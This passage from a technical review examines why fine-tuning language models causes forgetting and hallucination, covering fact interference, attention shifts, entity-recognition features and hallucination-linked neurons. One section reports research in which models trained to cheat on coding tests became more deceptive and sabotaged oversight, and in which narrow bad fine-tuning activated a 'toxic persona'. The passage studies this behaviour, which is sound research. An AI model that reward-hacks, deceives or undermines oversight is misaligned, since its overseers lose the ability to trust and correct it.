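The 15-point loss has three possible explanations. SFT may teach the model to answer regardless of what it knows, in which case any unknown facts should do similar harm. The network may have limited room for facts, so new ones displace old ones when it is nearly full. The damage should then be widespread and grow with the number of new facts. Or the representations of new and old facts may overlap, in which case new facts should mainly damage old facts about similar things.

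To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one a real country. Some had realistic names made by combining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place is in. The number of new facts ranged from one thousand to one million.

The model learned all the invented facts in both conditions and kept at least 90% accuracy on the known facts in its training data. Training on a million places with name-like names lowered held-out accuracy by up to 39 points from its peak, while places labeled with identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale. The damage depended on the name of the place and hardly at all on the answer. When invented names or identifiers replaced the real countries, name-like places still lowered accuracy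 by 38 to 41 points and identifiers by about 4.

Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine similarity between each kind of name and real cities in the model's last layer. They also trained a probe to recognise cities. Then they trained the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

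| Kind of name | Cosine with real cities | Probability of "city" from probe | Held-out loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rises with the cosine at every step, and the overlap existed before fine-tuning. The cosines kept the same order in two smaller repetitions. The probe is weaker evidence because it was reliable only in the last few layers, and its scores did not separate the conditions in one repetition.

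These results are hard to reconcile with the capacity account, because the network stored a million new facts with little loss. Even then, it was probably far from full. An eight-digit identifier takes 32 bits and a choice among 200 countries takes about 8, so a million facts take about 40 million bits, and the network has 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment therefore does not show what happens near the limit. But with this much spare capacity, the network could have learned 10,000 new names without losing 10 points of old knowledge, so capacity is a poor explanation of the loss.

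The case against behaviour cloning is less complete, because Kaplan and colleagues test a version in which the habit of answering spreads to every question equally. The model might instead learn to make up countries only for strings that begin with "Loc_" and continue to treat Milan normally, while a habit learned on Bergadena would transfer easily to real cities. Harm would then grow with the resemblance between new names and old ones, as interference also predicts. The experiment rules out an indiscriminate habit, but a habit that generalises by similarity could still contribute.

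### How far the old representations move

Interference should change the network's internal representations. Kaplan and colleagues recorded the middle-layer representation of each held-out place name and calculated its drift as 1 minus the cosine between its original and current directions. In the runs with 10,000 new facts, drift reached about 5% during the first epoch, whatever the new names looked like. It then rose to about 11% with name-like places when the model trained without self-distillation, but stayed near 5% with identifiers and with name-like places learned under self-distillation. The two low-drift runs also had little forgetting.

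Nobody moved the representations back to see whether the old answers returned, so drift and forgetting could be two effects of one cause. The held-out names also moved away from the new names, and the cosine similarity between the two groups fell by about 0.09. Kaplan and colleagues interpret this as the new names forming their own group and pushing the old ones aside.

The penalty cut the loss from about 10 points to about 3 when applied only to the 76 tokens to which the teacher gave the highest probability at each position, but it had no effect when applied to 76 random tokens. This suggests that the damage happens among plausible competing answers, as when one country's name becomes more probable than another's.

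### Bergadena, Greece and Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the network's factual knowledge as an associative memory, a matrix that stores pairs. Each place x has a key, k_x, which is its internal representation. Each country y has an output direction, u_y. The memory W is the sum of one matrix, u_country k_xᵀ, for every place it stores. When asked about x, the network gives each country the score

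s_y(x) = u_y · W k_x

and answers with the highest-scoring one. If every key had length 1 and all keys were at right angles, Milan's key would retrieve only "Italy". Since the keys overlap, it also retrieves a little of what the memory holds for other places.

Now suppose the model trains on "Bergadena is in Greece". The gradient of the cross-entropy loss raises the correct answer and lowers the other answers in proportion to the probability that the model gives them. One training step with learning rate η therefore changes the memory by

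ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ,

where ū is the average output direction, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Multiplying this change by Milan's key gives its effect on the old fact:

change in s_y(Milan) = η u_y · (u_Greece − ū) × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan).

The factor before the multiplication sign depends only on the answers, and the factor after it is the overlap between the two keys. Suppose a step raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 0.1. The same step raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.07 if the key overlap is 0.7, but by only 0.005 if the overlap is 0.05. If Italy leads Greece by 1.4 on the question about Milan and nothing else changes, closing the gap would take 20 steps with the larger overlap and 280 with the smaller one.

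Other new places are in Peru or Japan, so the pushes on Milan go in different directions and partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk. Their squares add up. For M new facts, the relevant total is

S = M × (mean squared overlap with the old key),

and the typical disturbance grows with √S. Elhage and colleagues use the same kind of sum, of squared overlaps, to measure how far a feature shares its direction with all the others. It can differ greatly from the entanglement measure of Li and colleagues. A thousand overlaps of 0.05 add up to a sum of 2.5, although the largest of them is tiny.

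With 10,000 new facts, an overlap of 0.3 gives S = 10,000 × 0.09 = 900, and an overlap of 0.05 gives 10,000 × 0.0025 = 25. The total is 36 times as large in the first case, so the typical disturbance is six times as large. Kaplan and colleagues then estimate the chance of forgetting an old fact as

Pr(forget) ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d))),

where m is the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival before fine-tuning, d is the number of dimensions, and g is some decreasing function. A smaller lead makes forgetting more likely, which fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown facts. The model also suggests why limiting the size of weight changes helps so little. Such a limit treats a change that points towards Milan's key in the same way as one that misses it.

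### Where the memory model fails

The formula can be checked against the cosines that Kaplan and colleagues report. The table uses the last-layer averages for S.

| New facts | Kind of name | S from reported cosine | Held-out loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Identifier | 2,025 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | Name-like | 5,041 | 10.3 |
| 1,000,000 | Identifier | 202,500 | about 4 |
| 1,000,000 | Name-like | 504,100 | up to 39 |

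The formula predicts that a million identifiers will cause more forgetting than 10,000 name-like places, because their accumulated overlap, S, is about 40 times as large. They caused less than half as much. These values of S use the square of the average cosine, which only approximates the mean squared overlap, but exact values would lead to the same wrong prediction. The mean square is never below the square of the average, so S for the identifiers is at least 202,500. No cosine exceeds 1, so S for the places is at most 10,000.

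Using the raw cosine is a likely cause of the wrong order. A language model's activations often share a large common component whatever the text, which would give even an identifier and a city a cosine of 0.45. It makes sense to subtract this component because Kaplan and colleagues balanced the countries, so the pushes that reach Milan through a component common to all names should favour every country about equally and mostly cancel. To illustrate with invented numbers, if subtraction left overlaps of 0.01 for identifiers and 0.3 for name-like places, a million identifiers would give S = 100 and 10,000 name-like places would give S = 900, which is the right order. The paper's appendix on the cosines does not mention this correction.

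The derivation does not support comparisons between different numbers of facts. It assumes that no two new facts share a country and that the old fact's country does not occur among the new ones. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their data break both assumptions. They show that repeated countries increase the constant in front of S, and that the ordering by S holds as long as the amount of repetition stays fixed. But repetition increases with the number of facts. With about 200 countries, each occurs about 50 times among 10,000 facts and 5,000 times among a million. The derivation also assumes a limit on the total probability that the model gives any one country across all the new places, but that total must grow with the number of places if the model expects a country as the answer. The result about S is also an upper limit on the disturbance, and a higher limit does not guarantee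 a larger disturbance.

Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative and say that it "predicts orderings, not a functional form", so they don't claim to predict how many points a model will lose. But the failed comparison still counts against their account, because whether a million identifiers do more harm than 10,000 names is a question of order.

The model does correctly rank the four kinds of name at 10,000 facts, but this is only modest support, since any explanation in which harm grows with resemblance would give the same ranking. The derivation also assumes that every key stays fixed during training, but the drift measurements show that the keys of the held-out places moved, and moved most in the run with the most forgetting. Some of the loss may come from changes in Milan's own key, which the formula leaves out.

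### Shared wording and lost attention

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, propose a different mechanism for the same kind of loss. A transformer answering a question divides its attention among the earlier tokens in shares that add up to one. They argue that learning new facts reduces the share given to the name in the question, so the model relies more on the surrounding words.

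One experiment used 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. Further pretraining taught the model the facts about 2,000 of them. Facts about half of those 2,000 were used as known facts in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and facts about the other half were used as test questions. Facts about the remaining 1,000 people were used as unknown facts in SFT. When all the SFT facts of one type, such as university, were unknown, accuracy on test questions of that type fell by more than half. Accuracy on the other types and on real facts also fell, as did the model's attention to the names.

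The mix of facts mattered as much as their number. Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of the known facts of one type with unknown ones. When they kept the remaining known facts, accuracy fell slowly until the unknown facts dominated. When they removed the remaining known facts but used the same number of unknown ones, accuracy fell steeply even if the share replaced was low. The associative-memory formula cannot explain this difference because it adds up the effects of new facts but leaves out the effect of training on old ones.

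To test whether attention was the cause, Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values. Accuracy recovered substantially on questions of the affected type and on real facts. But on the real facts, attention to the names fell even further than it had without the penalty. They say this is because the penalty also blocks the rise in attention that known facts normally produce. That may be so, but something else must also be helping a model that answers better while attending less to the name.

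In another experiment, a model trained on unknown facts first and known ones at the end. When known facts made up 20% of the data, its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples at random worked less well. The late examples also improved accuracy on types of fact they did not cover, which suggests that much of the old knowledge had survived.

Dang and colleagues also tested how the damage spreads between tasks. They trained the model on unknown facts in one reasoning task and tested it on variants that changed the wording, the meaning or both.

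| Wording | Meaning | Share of tokens in common | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1.00 | 25.6% |
| Similar | Same | 0.97 | 18.8% |
| Similar | Different | 0.89 | 16.6% |
| Different | Same | 0.62 | 6.7% |
| Different | Different | 0.52 | 5.9% |

When tasks had the same meaning, using different rather than similar wording cut the loss by about 12 points. Changing the meaning while keeping the wording similar cut it by about 2. This casts doubt on describing the Bergadena effect as "semantic" overlap. Invented places with name-like names share pieces of spelling with real places, so Kaplan and colleagues varied spelling and meaning together, and either could make the representations overlap.

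Shared wording cannot be the whole explanation either. The questions about identifiers had the same wording as the held-out questions about places, apart from the name, but training on them did almost no damage. The known facts in the training data may have limited the damage, but the name-like runs also included known facts, and the damage there was far greater. The similarity of the names must therefore matter as well as the similarity of the questions.

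### Forgetting without a measure of doubt

The held-out questions behind the 15-point loss all concern facts the model had already learned. They are suited to detecting lost knowledge, but they cannot show whether SFT also makes a model hallucinate more often about facts it never learned. A model could retain every old fact and still invent a birthday for someone absent from its training data. Kaplan and colleagues themselves distinguish forgetting from hallucinations caused by gaps in pretraining.

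They also did not measure confidence, either by asking the models how sure they were or by comparing the models' probabilities with their accuracy. They scored answers as right or wrong and did not train the models to abstain. Their experiments therefore explain how a model gives a wrong answer, but not why it gives that answer with no sign of doubt.

The associative-memory model suggests that some of these errors begin with the language model uncertain. When Greece first overtakes Italy as the answer for Milan, their scores are nearly equal, so the model gives them similar probabilities. A user would still see only "Greece", because the training examples taught the model to reply with a single name.

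## Features shared by hallucination and other behaviours

Fine-tuning could also make a model fabricate more without changing the facts it has stored. Something in the network must determine whether the model answers a question or declines. If the features involved also drive other behaviour, such as agreeing with the user or playing a character, then training aimed at that behaviour will change how often the model makes things up.

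Hallucination and another behaviour might depend on separate directions that overlap, or on the same direction. Only the first case is interference in the strict sense. In the second, the shared direction is a common cause, and a larger network with more room for features would not separate the two behaviours. Published studies rarely establish which case applies.

### How familiar names switch off a refusal

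Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions. An "I don't know" response is active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress it. Anthropic suggests that many hallucinations happen when this suppression misfires, for instance when the model recognises a name but has not stored the fact the user wants.

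Fine-tuning could make this worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model declines to answer whenever its refusal score is above zero, and that the score is 2 minus the strength of the familiarity feature. A stranger's name has a strength of 0, so the score is 2 and the model declines. A famous athlete's name has a strength of 5, so the score is −3 and the model answers. The name of a minor official who appeared a few times in the training text might have a strength of 2.5, which makes the score −0.5, so the model gives a birthday it never learned. If fine-tuning lowers the default score from 2 to 1, the model will also start answering about people whose names have a strength between 1 and 2, although it knows no more about them than before.

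A similar mechanism exists in smaller open models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They left out the cases in between. Then they used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on the last token of the name, and gave each feature a separation score:

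s = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active.

For features that detect unknown entities, the subtraction is reversed. The most general feature of each type is the one whose lowest score across the four kinds of entity is highest, which excludes features that work only for athletes. In the smaller Gemma, one of the two selected features responds to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and the other responds to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*.

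To test whether this correlation is causal, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of each feature's direction to the chat model's activations while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma refuse almost every question. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player it had otherwise declined to discuss. They also edited the weights so that no part of the network could write to the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. The larger Gemma and Llama showed the same pattern more weakly.

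The weight edit is probably the better evidence because it removes a feature that was operating at its normal strength. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, and adding vectors that large may cause refusals through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

#### What else the feature does

Strengthening the unknown-entity feature also interferes with recall. Certain attention heads (units within an attention layer) copy facts from a name to the place where the model writes its answer, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to the name even when the model knew the entity. It also made the chat model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. A developer who used this feature to stop fabrication would lose correct answers too.

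The unknown-entity feature may be related to Dang and colleagues' finding that SFT on new facts reduces attention to the names in a question. Thousands of unfamiliar names in the training data might strengthen the feature, or make it activate on names the model does know. Neither study tested this. One objection is that a stronger unknown-entity feature should also produce more refusals, unless the model learned from the training examples to answer anyway.

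#### An old feature with a new use

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base models, so the entity features existed before fine-tuning. Google trained Gemma 2 to refuse during fine-tuning, using examples of refusals to reduce hallucination. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. This would mean that pretraining produced the entity features and fine-tuning connected them to refusal.

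Later training could weaken that connection again. This might be why the models of Shi and colleagues stopped refusing after reinforcement learning on solvable problems, but no one has yet checked by comparing the entity features before and after such training.

A model can also recognise a name and still have false information about it. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know*, conclude that internal states reflect patterns of knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. If they are right, a common misconception about a famous person would produce internal states that resemble those for accurate knowledge, and a familiarity check would not catch it.

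Ferrando and colleagues found one feature that comes closer to predicting errors. In an older Gemma chat model, a feature that responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation" was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, separating the two with an AUROC of 0.73. They measured it before the model began to answer, whereas Naboulsi's citation probe was applied to the words of the citation itself. A warning before the answer would come early enough to prevent an error, but the result is only a correlation.

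### Directions for traits

Researchers can also start from a trait, such as flattery or hallucination, and look for its direction in a model's activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, a method that needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The method automatically contrasts activations for and against the trait and takes the direction between them. A developer can then monitor how far the model's activations lie along that direction, or add a multiple of it while the model writes. Adding a negative multiple suppresses the trait.

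The textbook warns that fine-tuning can cause unwanted shifts in traits, and suggests correcting them with this kind of steering. It also cites work that extracted ten such vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" dimensions of human personality, and combined them by addition. That suggests developers can change at least some traits without changing all the others.

Persona vectors could show whether training a model for one trait also moves it towards fabrication, but not why. The hallucination direction is found by contrasting responses that fabricate with responses that don't, so a model that starts to fabricate more will probably move along it whatever the cause, even if the model is only imitating confident answers. It would be stronger evidence if the model no longer learned to fabricate when it was kept from moving along that direction during fine-tuning.

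### From a hacked reward to a persona

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), connects reward hacking with shared features. The researchers investigated why training on narrow bad examples can make a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 wrong answers from a single field, such as health or car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

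To find out what had changed inside the model, researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 that had risen most. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that affected misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest of these, feature 10 in the ranking by increase in activation, activates on quotations from morally dubious characters, and they call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others activate on sarcasm. Adding feature 10 to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them, so the feature has a causal role in the misbehaviour.

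One possible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. If the fine-tuning examples contain bad advice, strengthening a character who gives bad advice makes those examples more probable, which lowers the loss. This also strengthens the character's other behaviours. On this account, fine-tuning makes an existing feature more active rather than creating a new one, which is consistent with how easily the change can be reversed. A model that had become misaligned by training on insecure code was almost back to normal on the main test after 35 steps of supervised fine-tuning on secure code, although some other bad behaviours had not fully disappeared after 180 steps.

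#### Cheating on code and hallucinating elsewhere

In a separate experiment, the OpenAI team trained models to cheat on real coding problems. These models became more deceptive, hallucinated more and sabotaged oversight more often. They scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, which looks for malicious or illegal suggestions, but their toxic persona feature was more active.

In this case, reward hacking and entanglement would together explain hallucination. Training that rewards cheating on code would strengthen a feature that makes cheating more likely. Because the same feature also makes the model fabricate, the damage would spread beyond code to answers that the reward never scored. The argument from scoring rules requires a reward that favours guesses over abstentions on factual questions, but here a flaw in how developers score programs would be enough to cause hallucination.

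The evidence that training a model to cheat increases hallucination is much stronger than the evidence that a shared feature causes the increase. An intervention on training showed the increase in hallucination, but the accompanying rise in feature 10 is a correlation. When Wang and colleagues tested the causal link by steering, feature 10 produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. Feature 31, which responds to satire, did increase factual errors. For a shared feature to explain the increase in hallucination, feature 31 or a similar feature would have to become more active when a model learns to cheat, but the rise that the OpenAI team highlights is in feature 10.

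Feature 31 also has a weakness as an explanation of confident errors. A model that slips into satire produces falsehoods, but many of them will be absurd, and a reader may not take them as claims of fact. An invented birthday, by contrast, is plausible. Training data with obviously wrong advice tended to activate the satire feature, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. Subtly wrong advice also led to fewer absurd answers and slightly more misalignment overall. If any of the ten features contributes to ordinary hallucination, the understatement feature may be a better candidate than the satire feature, although this is speculation.

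The strongest features have directions that are more similar to one another than those of randomly chosen features, but not identical. This is overlap between behaviours in the strict sense, though its contribution to the spread of bad behaviour is unknown.

#### When a reward pays for wrong answers

Reinforcement learning can also cause broad misalignment, even without written examples to imitate. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in one field. The models again became misaligned in general, and some referred to characters such as "AntiGPT" in their chains of thought. Because a reward is a single number and can't convey a bad character's tone and attitude as a written example could, the researchers infer that training draws on a representation of such a persona that the model already has. However, a grader that rewards errors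 is an extreme case, and the result shows little about graders that merely fail to detect them.

When models were trained on mixtures of correct and subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were wrong, but the activation of feature 10 had already risen at 5%. Monitoring features might therefore catch some damage before a test of the model's answers does. To monitor for hallucination this way, a developer would first need to know which feature to track.

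### Neurons linked to over-compliance

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination shares a cause with other behaviours: over-compliance, the tendency to try to satisfy a request even at the expense of truth or safety. Someone who asks a question expects an answer, so an over-compliant model supplies one even if it has to make it up.

They worked with individual neurons in the feed-forward layers of six models. For each trivia question they sampled ten answers, and they kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. They measured how much each neuron contributed at each token as

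contribution = length of the neuron's own output vector / length of the layer's whole output vector,

and averaged this over the words that contained the factual claim. A classifier then learned to predict from these averages whether an answer was wrong, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight, fewer than one in a thousand, are the H-Neurons.

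The classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time on new answers to trivia questions, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. They also worked on most models for questions about things that do not exist, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap". But the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B was right only 43% of the time on these questions, which is worse than the classifier built on random neurons.

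Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor increased, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, follow a misleading text, drop a correct answer when the user objected, and help with harmful requests. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points of compliance per unit of scaling, raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased compliance by roughly 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. The rise was not always steady. As the factor grew, Gemma 3 4B gave in to objections more often at first and then less often.

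The intervention therefore connects the neurons to compliance, but the evidence connecting them to hallucination comes mainly from the classifier. Accepting a false premise is close to fabrication, but none of the four tests measures how often the model invents answers to ordinary factual questions. A single neuron also usually takes part in many features, and scaling it scales all of them. The same neurons could therefore affect both behaviours because the two features share them, even if no general trait of over-compliance causes both.

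In the test with misleading texts, a model counts as over-compliant if it follows the supplied text against its own memory, but departing from the text would be a faithfulness error. Suppressing these neurons could therefore reduce one kind of hallucination but increase faithfulness errors when the text is right and the model's memory is wrong. Gao and colleagues say that simple suppression is not an adequate remedy, because developers have to preserve the model's helpfulness.

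#### Did fine-tuning produce them?

Gao and colleagues also applied the classifiers from the fine-tuned models to the corresponding base models. The classifiers predicted errors better than chance for all six models on all three sets of questions. The H-Neurons' weights had changed less during fine-tuning than those of most other neurons. Their average rank, from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed), was about 0.97 in Mistral Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models.

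This is good evidence that the neurons carried information about errors before fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that their role stayed the same afterwards. Even if a neuron's own weights didn't change, fine-tuning may have altered the earlier layers that feed into it or how later layers respond to it. The evidence from base models also covers only whether the neurons predict errors, not whether they already promoted compliance. Fine-tuning may have created the link to compliance, as it apparently did the link between entity recognition and refusal.

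#### An independent check

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the detection and suppression experiments on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma. Detection worked again, with an AUROC for Gemma of 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine. Suppression gave small and rather awkward results. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

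| Model and questions | Neurons silenced | Unchanged | Neurons doubled | Random neurons instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Silencing the supposed hallucination neurons or doubling their activations made both models slightly less accurate. Cavus and colleagues say the statistically significant drop confirms that the neurons have a causal effect, but a change in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a change in hallucination. Their scoring counts refusals as incorrect, so the score would fall if a correct answer became a refusal and stay the same if a fabrication did. They also didn't test the models' other abilities, and they acknowledge that silencing the neurons may just have made the models worse in general. The same scoring affected their training data, where consistent refusals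 could count as hallucinations, whereas Gao and colleagues had excluded refusals.

The neurons are not unique either. Of the 22 selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. If ten neurons rise and fall together, a classifier penalised for every weight will keep one almost arbitrarily and drop the other nine. Refitting the classifier on resampled data changed the selection considerably. Cavus and colleagues measure agreement between two selections as the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in either, and the average was between 0.45 and 0.69. Two sets of eight neurons with five in common would score 0.45.

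The signal is more stable than the selection of neurons. A classifier trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.87 on biomedical questions, although only four neurons were selected for both subjects. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the method samples from a larger group of correlated neurons. A direction spread over many neurons would produce this pattern. Three neurons were selected in both Gemma and MedGemma, despite the different questions, so some of the structure seems to survive further fine-tuning.

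### Doubt that may not reach the answer

A model whose activations contain signs of an upcoming error should in principle be able to hedge or decline to answer. To explain why it does not, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) argued in the March version of *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* that models detect uncertainty reliably, but that the signal lies in directions with little influence on the output. This explanation does not require fabrication to overlap with another trait.

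They compared activations on 500 factual questions that the models answered well with activations on impossible questions and on questions that the models usually got wrong. At each layer they defined a boundary direction,

b = (μ_uncertain − μ_factual) / ‖μ_uncertain − μ_factual‖,

where each μ is the average activation for one kind of question. The two groups separated clearly, and the distance between them grew through the layers. Uncertain questions also produced more scattered activations. The paper describes their local dimensionality, a measure of how many directions nearby points spread into, as two to three times that of factual questions. The figures it gives for three language models are only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as large, and the higher ratio comes from an image generator.

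In the main intervention, a classifier read the activations of two small base models and estimated the probability that a question was uncertain. Ruscio and Thompson then increased the score of a word such as "unsure" by an amount proportional to that probability. On the questions that the models usually got wrong, refusals rose from 0% to 100% in Llama 3.2 3B and to 99.75% in Qwen2.5 3B. This confirms that a classifier can tell the two sets of questions apart, but it is weak evidence of a broken connection, because a large enough increase will make any model produce the word. A useful test would also count refusals on questions that the model can answer, but the reported results cover only the uncertain ones. The two sets also came from different sources, so the classifier may have responded partly to subject or wording.

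The control experiment is a bigger problem for the argument. If the output were unusually insensitive to the boundary direction, a push along it should change the output less than a push in a random direction. Small pushes had about the same effect whether they were along the boundary direction or a random one. Large pushes had more effect along the boundary direction, changing Llama's most likely next token in 66% of cases in the late layers, compared with 43% for random directions. So the boundary direction appears to influence the output at least as much as a random one does. On factual questions, pushing along it also made Llama fall into repetitive loops in 55% of cases and Qwen in 16%.

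The March version makes two claims about fine-tuning that are hard to reconcile. It reports the disconnection in base models, which had never refused, but it also suggests that post-training weakened the output's sensitivity to the boundary. The evidence for the second claim is that sensitivity was higher in pretraining checkpoints of OLMo than in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen. Because these are different models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

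#### A narrower claim about the first word

Ruscio and Thompson have since retitled and rewritten the paper, and its main argument is no longer about uncertainty. They examine whether the first token of the correct answer is readable in the middle layers when the model gives a wrong answer. They count it as readable if it scores higher there than other answers of the same type, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace. The rewrite also corrects errors in the version submitted for review. The most serious was that the code applied a normalisation step twice. As a result, one model's reconstructed top choice matched its real one only 16% of the time.

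Eight models answered 500 questions about mostly obscure facts and got between 14% and 28% right. In 10% to 16% of the failures, three different methods of reading the models' layers all found the correct token. Each method alone found it in 23% to 43% of the failures. A probe trained on the true answers found the correct token 14 to 21 percentage points more often than one trained on random labels, so the readings are not just an artefact of the method.

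For these questions, the model may still hold part of the fact but output something else. Further evidence comes from questions that the model answered correctly in one phrasing but not in another. Transferring activations from the successful run to the failing one could restore the correct first token. In such cases the model had the knowledge, and the wording determined whether it reached the answer.

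Ruscio and Thompson also edited the final activations to raise the support for the correct token to the level found in successful answers. For most models, this recovered the first token in most failures (91% for Qwen2.5 3B). Most of the complete answers were still wrong because the model continued from the right first token to a wrong ending. The edit also requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it cannot be used as a remedy. Failures with a readable answer were no easier to repair than the others, which is surprising if readability means that the model has the answer but fails to use it.

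Two of the eight models appear in both a base and an instruction-tuned version, which allows a rough check on fine-tuning. The share of failures with a readable answer was 14.9% for the base Llama 3.2 3B and 12.8% for the tuned version, compared with 9.8% for the base Qwen2.5 3B and 10.8% for the tuned version. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in each figure. At least in these two families, the gap between what a reader can decode and what the model answers already existed after pretraining, and post-training hardly changed it.

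## Tests that would tell the causes apart

Researchers have mostly tested one explanation at a time, and many of their results would fit another explanation equally well. To separate the causes, an experiment has to change one while holding the others constant.

### What each cause predicts

The table shows the expected effect of five manipulations if each cause acted alone. It lists the two forms of feature entanglement, overlap between stored facts and overlap between behaviours, as separate causes.

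| Manipulation | Reward hacking | Overlap between facts | Overlap between behaviours | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise errors in the reward, with the same training questions | Fewer errors, more abstentions | Lost facts stay lost, though the model may decline more | Changes even in behaviour that the reward never scored | Errors fall below their level after SFT |
| Make new entities resemble known ones less, with the same reward | No change | Fewer known facts lost | No change | No change, unless the habit spreads by resemblance |
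| Permit abstention in the prompt | Fewer errors | Little change if the model does not notice the loss | Fewer errors if the prompt affects the shared feature | Fewer errors |
| Train on known facts only | Errors persist if the reward still favours guessing | Few known facts lost | No change if the examples still teach the other behaviour | Fewer guesses |
| Restore the original activations | Abstentions return, but no new correct answers | Lost correct answers return | Both behaviours revert together | Abstentions return, but no new correct answers |

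Some evidence supports the first four manipulations. Wei and colleagues changed the score for abstaining while keeping the training questions fixed, and the error rate changed with the score. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a similar effect in long answers. Using a language model's general judgement of quality as the reward increased hallucination, while a pass-or-fail reward that penalised any incorrect content reduced it most. But a penalty on errors can also suppress a habit that the model learned in SFT, so its success does not show that an earlier reward caused the errors.

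Kaplan and colleagues varied how closely new places resembled known ones, but they used only SFT, so there was no reward to hold constant. The best evidence on permission to abstain comes from Naboulsi, whose note that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation cut the share of answers with any citation from 67.7% to 31.9%. This is a weak test because we would expect the same fall whatever made the model answer too readily.

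Training on known facts prevented most of the forgetting in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) applied the idea to longer answers by matching the SFT examples to what the model already knew. All of its methods except FLAME increased the share of supported claims. FLAME relies on text the model generates, which the paper describes as an unreliable guide to what the model knows. Behaviour cloning and overlap between facts both predict the improvement, because the matched examples give the model less practice in answering without knowledge and contain fewer new facts.

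Nobody seems to have tested whether restoring a model's original activations brings back facts it lost in SFT. One could run the original model on "Which country is Milan in?", copy its middle-layer activations at "Milan" into the fine-tuned model, and check whether the fine-tuned model answers "Italy" again. Copying in the activations for another Italian city would serve as a control, since the recovery might come from a general push towards Italy. Copying the final layer would not be informative, because it would reproduce the original model's answer whatever had gone wrong.

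If "Italy" returned, the damage would probably lie in how the fine-tuned model represents Milan. Interference could still be the cause if "Italy" did not return, because in Kaplan and colleagues' memory model the key for Milan stays fixed and the new facts alter the weights applied to it. Restoring the key alone would therefore not help.

### A crossed experiment

An experiment that varies both the reward and the entity overlap could show whether each cause produces its own pattern of hallucinations. It needs four copies of one model and three sets of test questions.

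1. Before training, sort real questions into those that the model always answers correctly and those that it has never been able to answer. Add unanswerable questions about invented places.
2. Train two copies with SFT on 10,000 new facts about places with name-like names, and two on the same facts about places with random identifiers. Give all four the same known facts and the same examples of "I don't know".
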